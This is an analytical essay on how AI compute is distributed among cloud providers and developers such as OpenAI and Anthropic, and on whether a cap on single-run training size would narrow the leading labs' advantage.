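Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer that rents from several of them can use each company's sites. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, then signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic used Amazon and Google, then added CoreWeave and SpaceX in the spring of 2026.

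The SpaceX deal shows that a company may choose its sites with little planning. Anthropic announced in May that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data center that SpaceXAI had built for itself, and probably had it running within a month, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire cloud bill for 2025, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A company designing its network from scratch wouldn't do this, but Anthropic's annualized revenue had gone from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and the chips already existed.

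Chip type also affects where Anthropic's compute is located. Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia GPUs and TPUs made up the rest. Trainium chips are in Amazon's data centers, so customers have to use those sites to get them. Mixing chip types in one synchronous run would make the faster chips wait for the slower ones, which is another reason for Anthropic to run separate systems.

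#### Customers and partners

Both companies also sell their models through cloud providers. Anthropic's Claude runs on platforms operated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI's total excludes Microsoft's own service for OpenAI's models, which might add as much as 25%. The developers may not control this capacity, so they can't necessarily move it to research when they need a larger training run.

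Fear of depending on one partner would also explain the contracts, though this is an inference and neither company gives it as a reason in the statements above. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and two of Anthropic's compute suppliers, Google and SpaceXAI, sell competing models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic plans to move further away from cloud providers by leasing data centers itself, and has discussed securing at least 10 GW over several years. It still needs help to do this because it lacks a strong credit rating, and Google is guaranteeing one of the projects.

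### What the companies use their compute for

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 the R&D share was higher, and most of it went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Anthropic used most of its 2025 compute for research and training.

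No finer breakdown for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. But if experiments again took more than half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, these estimates imply that final training runs took less than roughly a quarter of its total compute. Some of that would have gone to reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide among sites.

A run's share of annual compute can understate how many chips it used at once. A run that used every OpenAI R&D chip for three months would account for only a quarter of the year's R&D compute. The number of GPUs is a better guide to size, and the GPT-6 Astra run used more than 100,000. If those were GB200s, which Epoch AI rates at 2.53 H100-equivalents each, 100,000 of them would equal about 15% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it has now.

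### Would a shared ceiling help rivals catch up?

Suppose the leading company has 10 million H100s for research and a rival has 2.5 million. With no limit on the size of a run, the leader could put four times as much compute into its best model. If no run could use more than 2.5 million chips, both could train equally large models, and the leader could use its extra chips for more runs but not a larger one. A limit also gives smaller companies time to catch up. If compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, a company with a quarter of the leader's compute reaches the limit one year after the leader.

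No developer had reached that point by the end of 2025, when OpenAI's entire fleet was smaller than 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI considered likely, and half of it still goes to R&D, OpenAI will have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents for research. The question will then matter in practice, at least if the company can connect enough of them.

#### How much of the lead would disappear

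The example's ceiling is too strict, because a system larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit of 2.5 million GPUs still does more work. Based on their estimate of how efficiency declines, 10 million chips would do 2.5 to 2.8 times as much work as 2.5 million. The leader's advantage in training compute would therefore shrink from fourfold to a little under threefold.

What matters next is how much a larger run improves the model. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to synchronous training gives a rough idea:

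1. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times as much compute trains a model with twice as many parameters.
2. In the formula, loss is proportional to *N*^−0.0953, so doubling *N* lowers it by about 6%.
3. With only 2.5 to 2.8 times as much compute, loss falls by 4% to 5%.

The soft ceiling would therefore take away a quarter to a third of what the leader gains from its larger run. These numbers need a lot of caution because the formula comes from models with at most 2.4 billion parameters, and a given drop in loss can mean a small or a large difference in what a model can do. If such differences matter little, a ceiling wouldn't help rivals much, since the leader's larger run would give it little advantage even without one.

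There is some evidence that rivals can keep up with less compute even without a ceiling. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". It also thought Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, although DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic and perhaps as much as OpenAI.

#### What the surplus buys

The argument undervalues the leader's other 7.5 million chips, which could run experiments. Epoch AI says a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If those experiments lead to better training methods, the leader gets a better model from a final run of the same size. The chips could also generate training data or attempts for reinforcement learning.

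They could instead run more copies of the finished model. DeepSeek's service worked on about 50 answers at a time per GPU, counting the GPUs that process prompts. At that ratio, a million H100s could write 50 million answers at once, though the number would be lower for a larger model. Two companies with equally good models would then still differ in how many customers they could serve and how much work their models could do for them.

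OpenAI took this side in its memo to investors. It wrote that the gap between its capacity and Anthropic's matters "because compute is now a product constraint", as quoted by taekim, and argued that too little compute eventually hampers product development as well as service. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors, and its claim that the gap was widening conflicts with the outside forecasts of equal capacity by the end of 2026. But the basic point holds whichever company is ahead. Customers pay for inference and the revenue pays for more chips, and this cycle never requires a larger training run.

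The engineering also favors large companies. Meta ran a full-scale test on 98,304 GPUs, and even it couldn't get them back to repeat the test. A company with a tenth as many chips can't find out what breaks at that size. Smaller companies can still gain part of this advantage, because Meta, Google and DeepSeek publish many of their methods, Nvidia sells software for training across sites, and a developer that rents a finished campus gets its landlord's network along with the chips. The leader may overcome a limit first, but it probably can't keep its method secret for very long.

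The reply is stronger on present evidence. A ceiling on a single run narrows developers' leads most if they put most of their compute into that run, and OpenAI apparently puts in less than a quarter. Only a large change in how companies use compute would reverse this, and the growth of inference and reinforcement learning makes such a change less likely.

Compute may become more concentrated even while the largest runs stay well below any limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.
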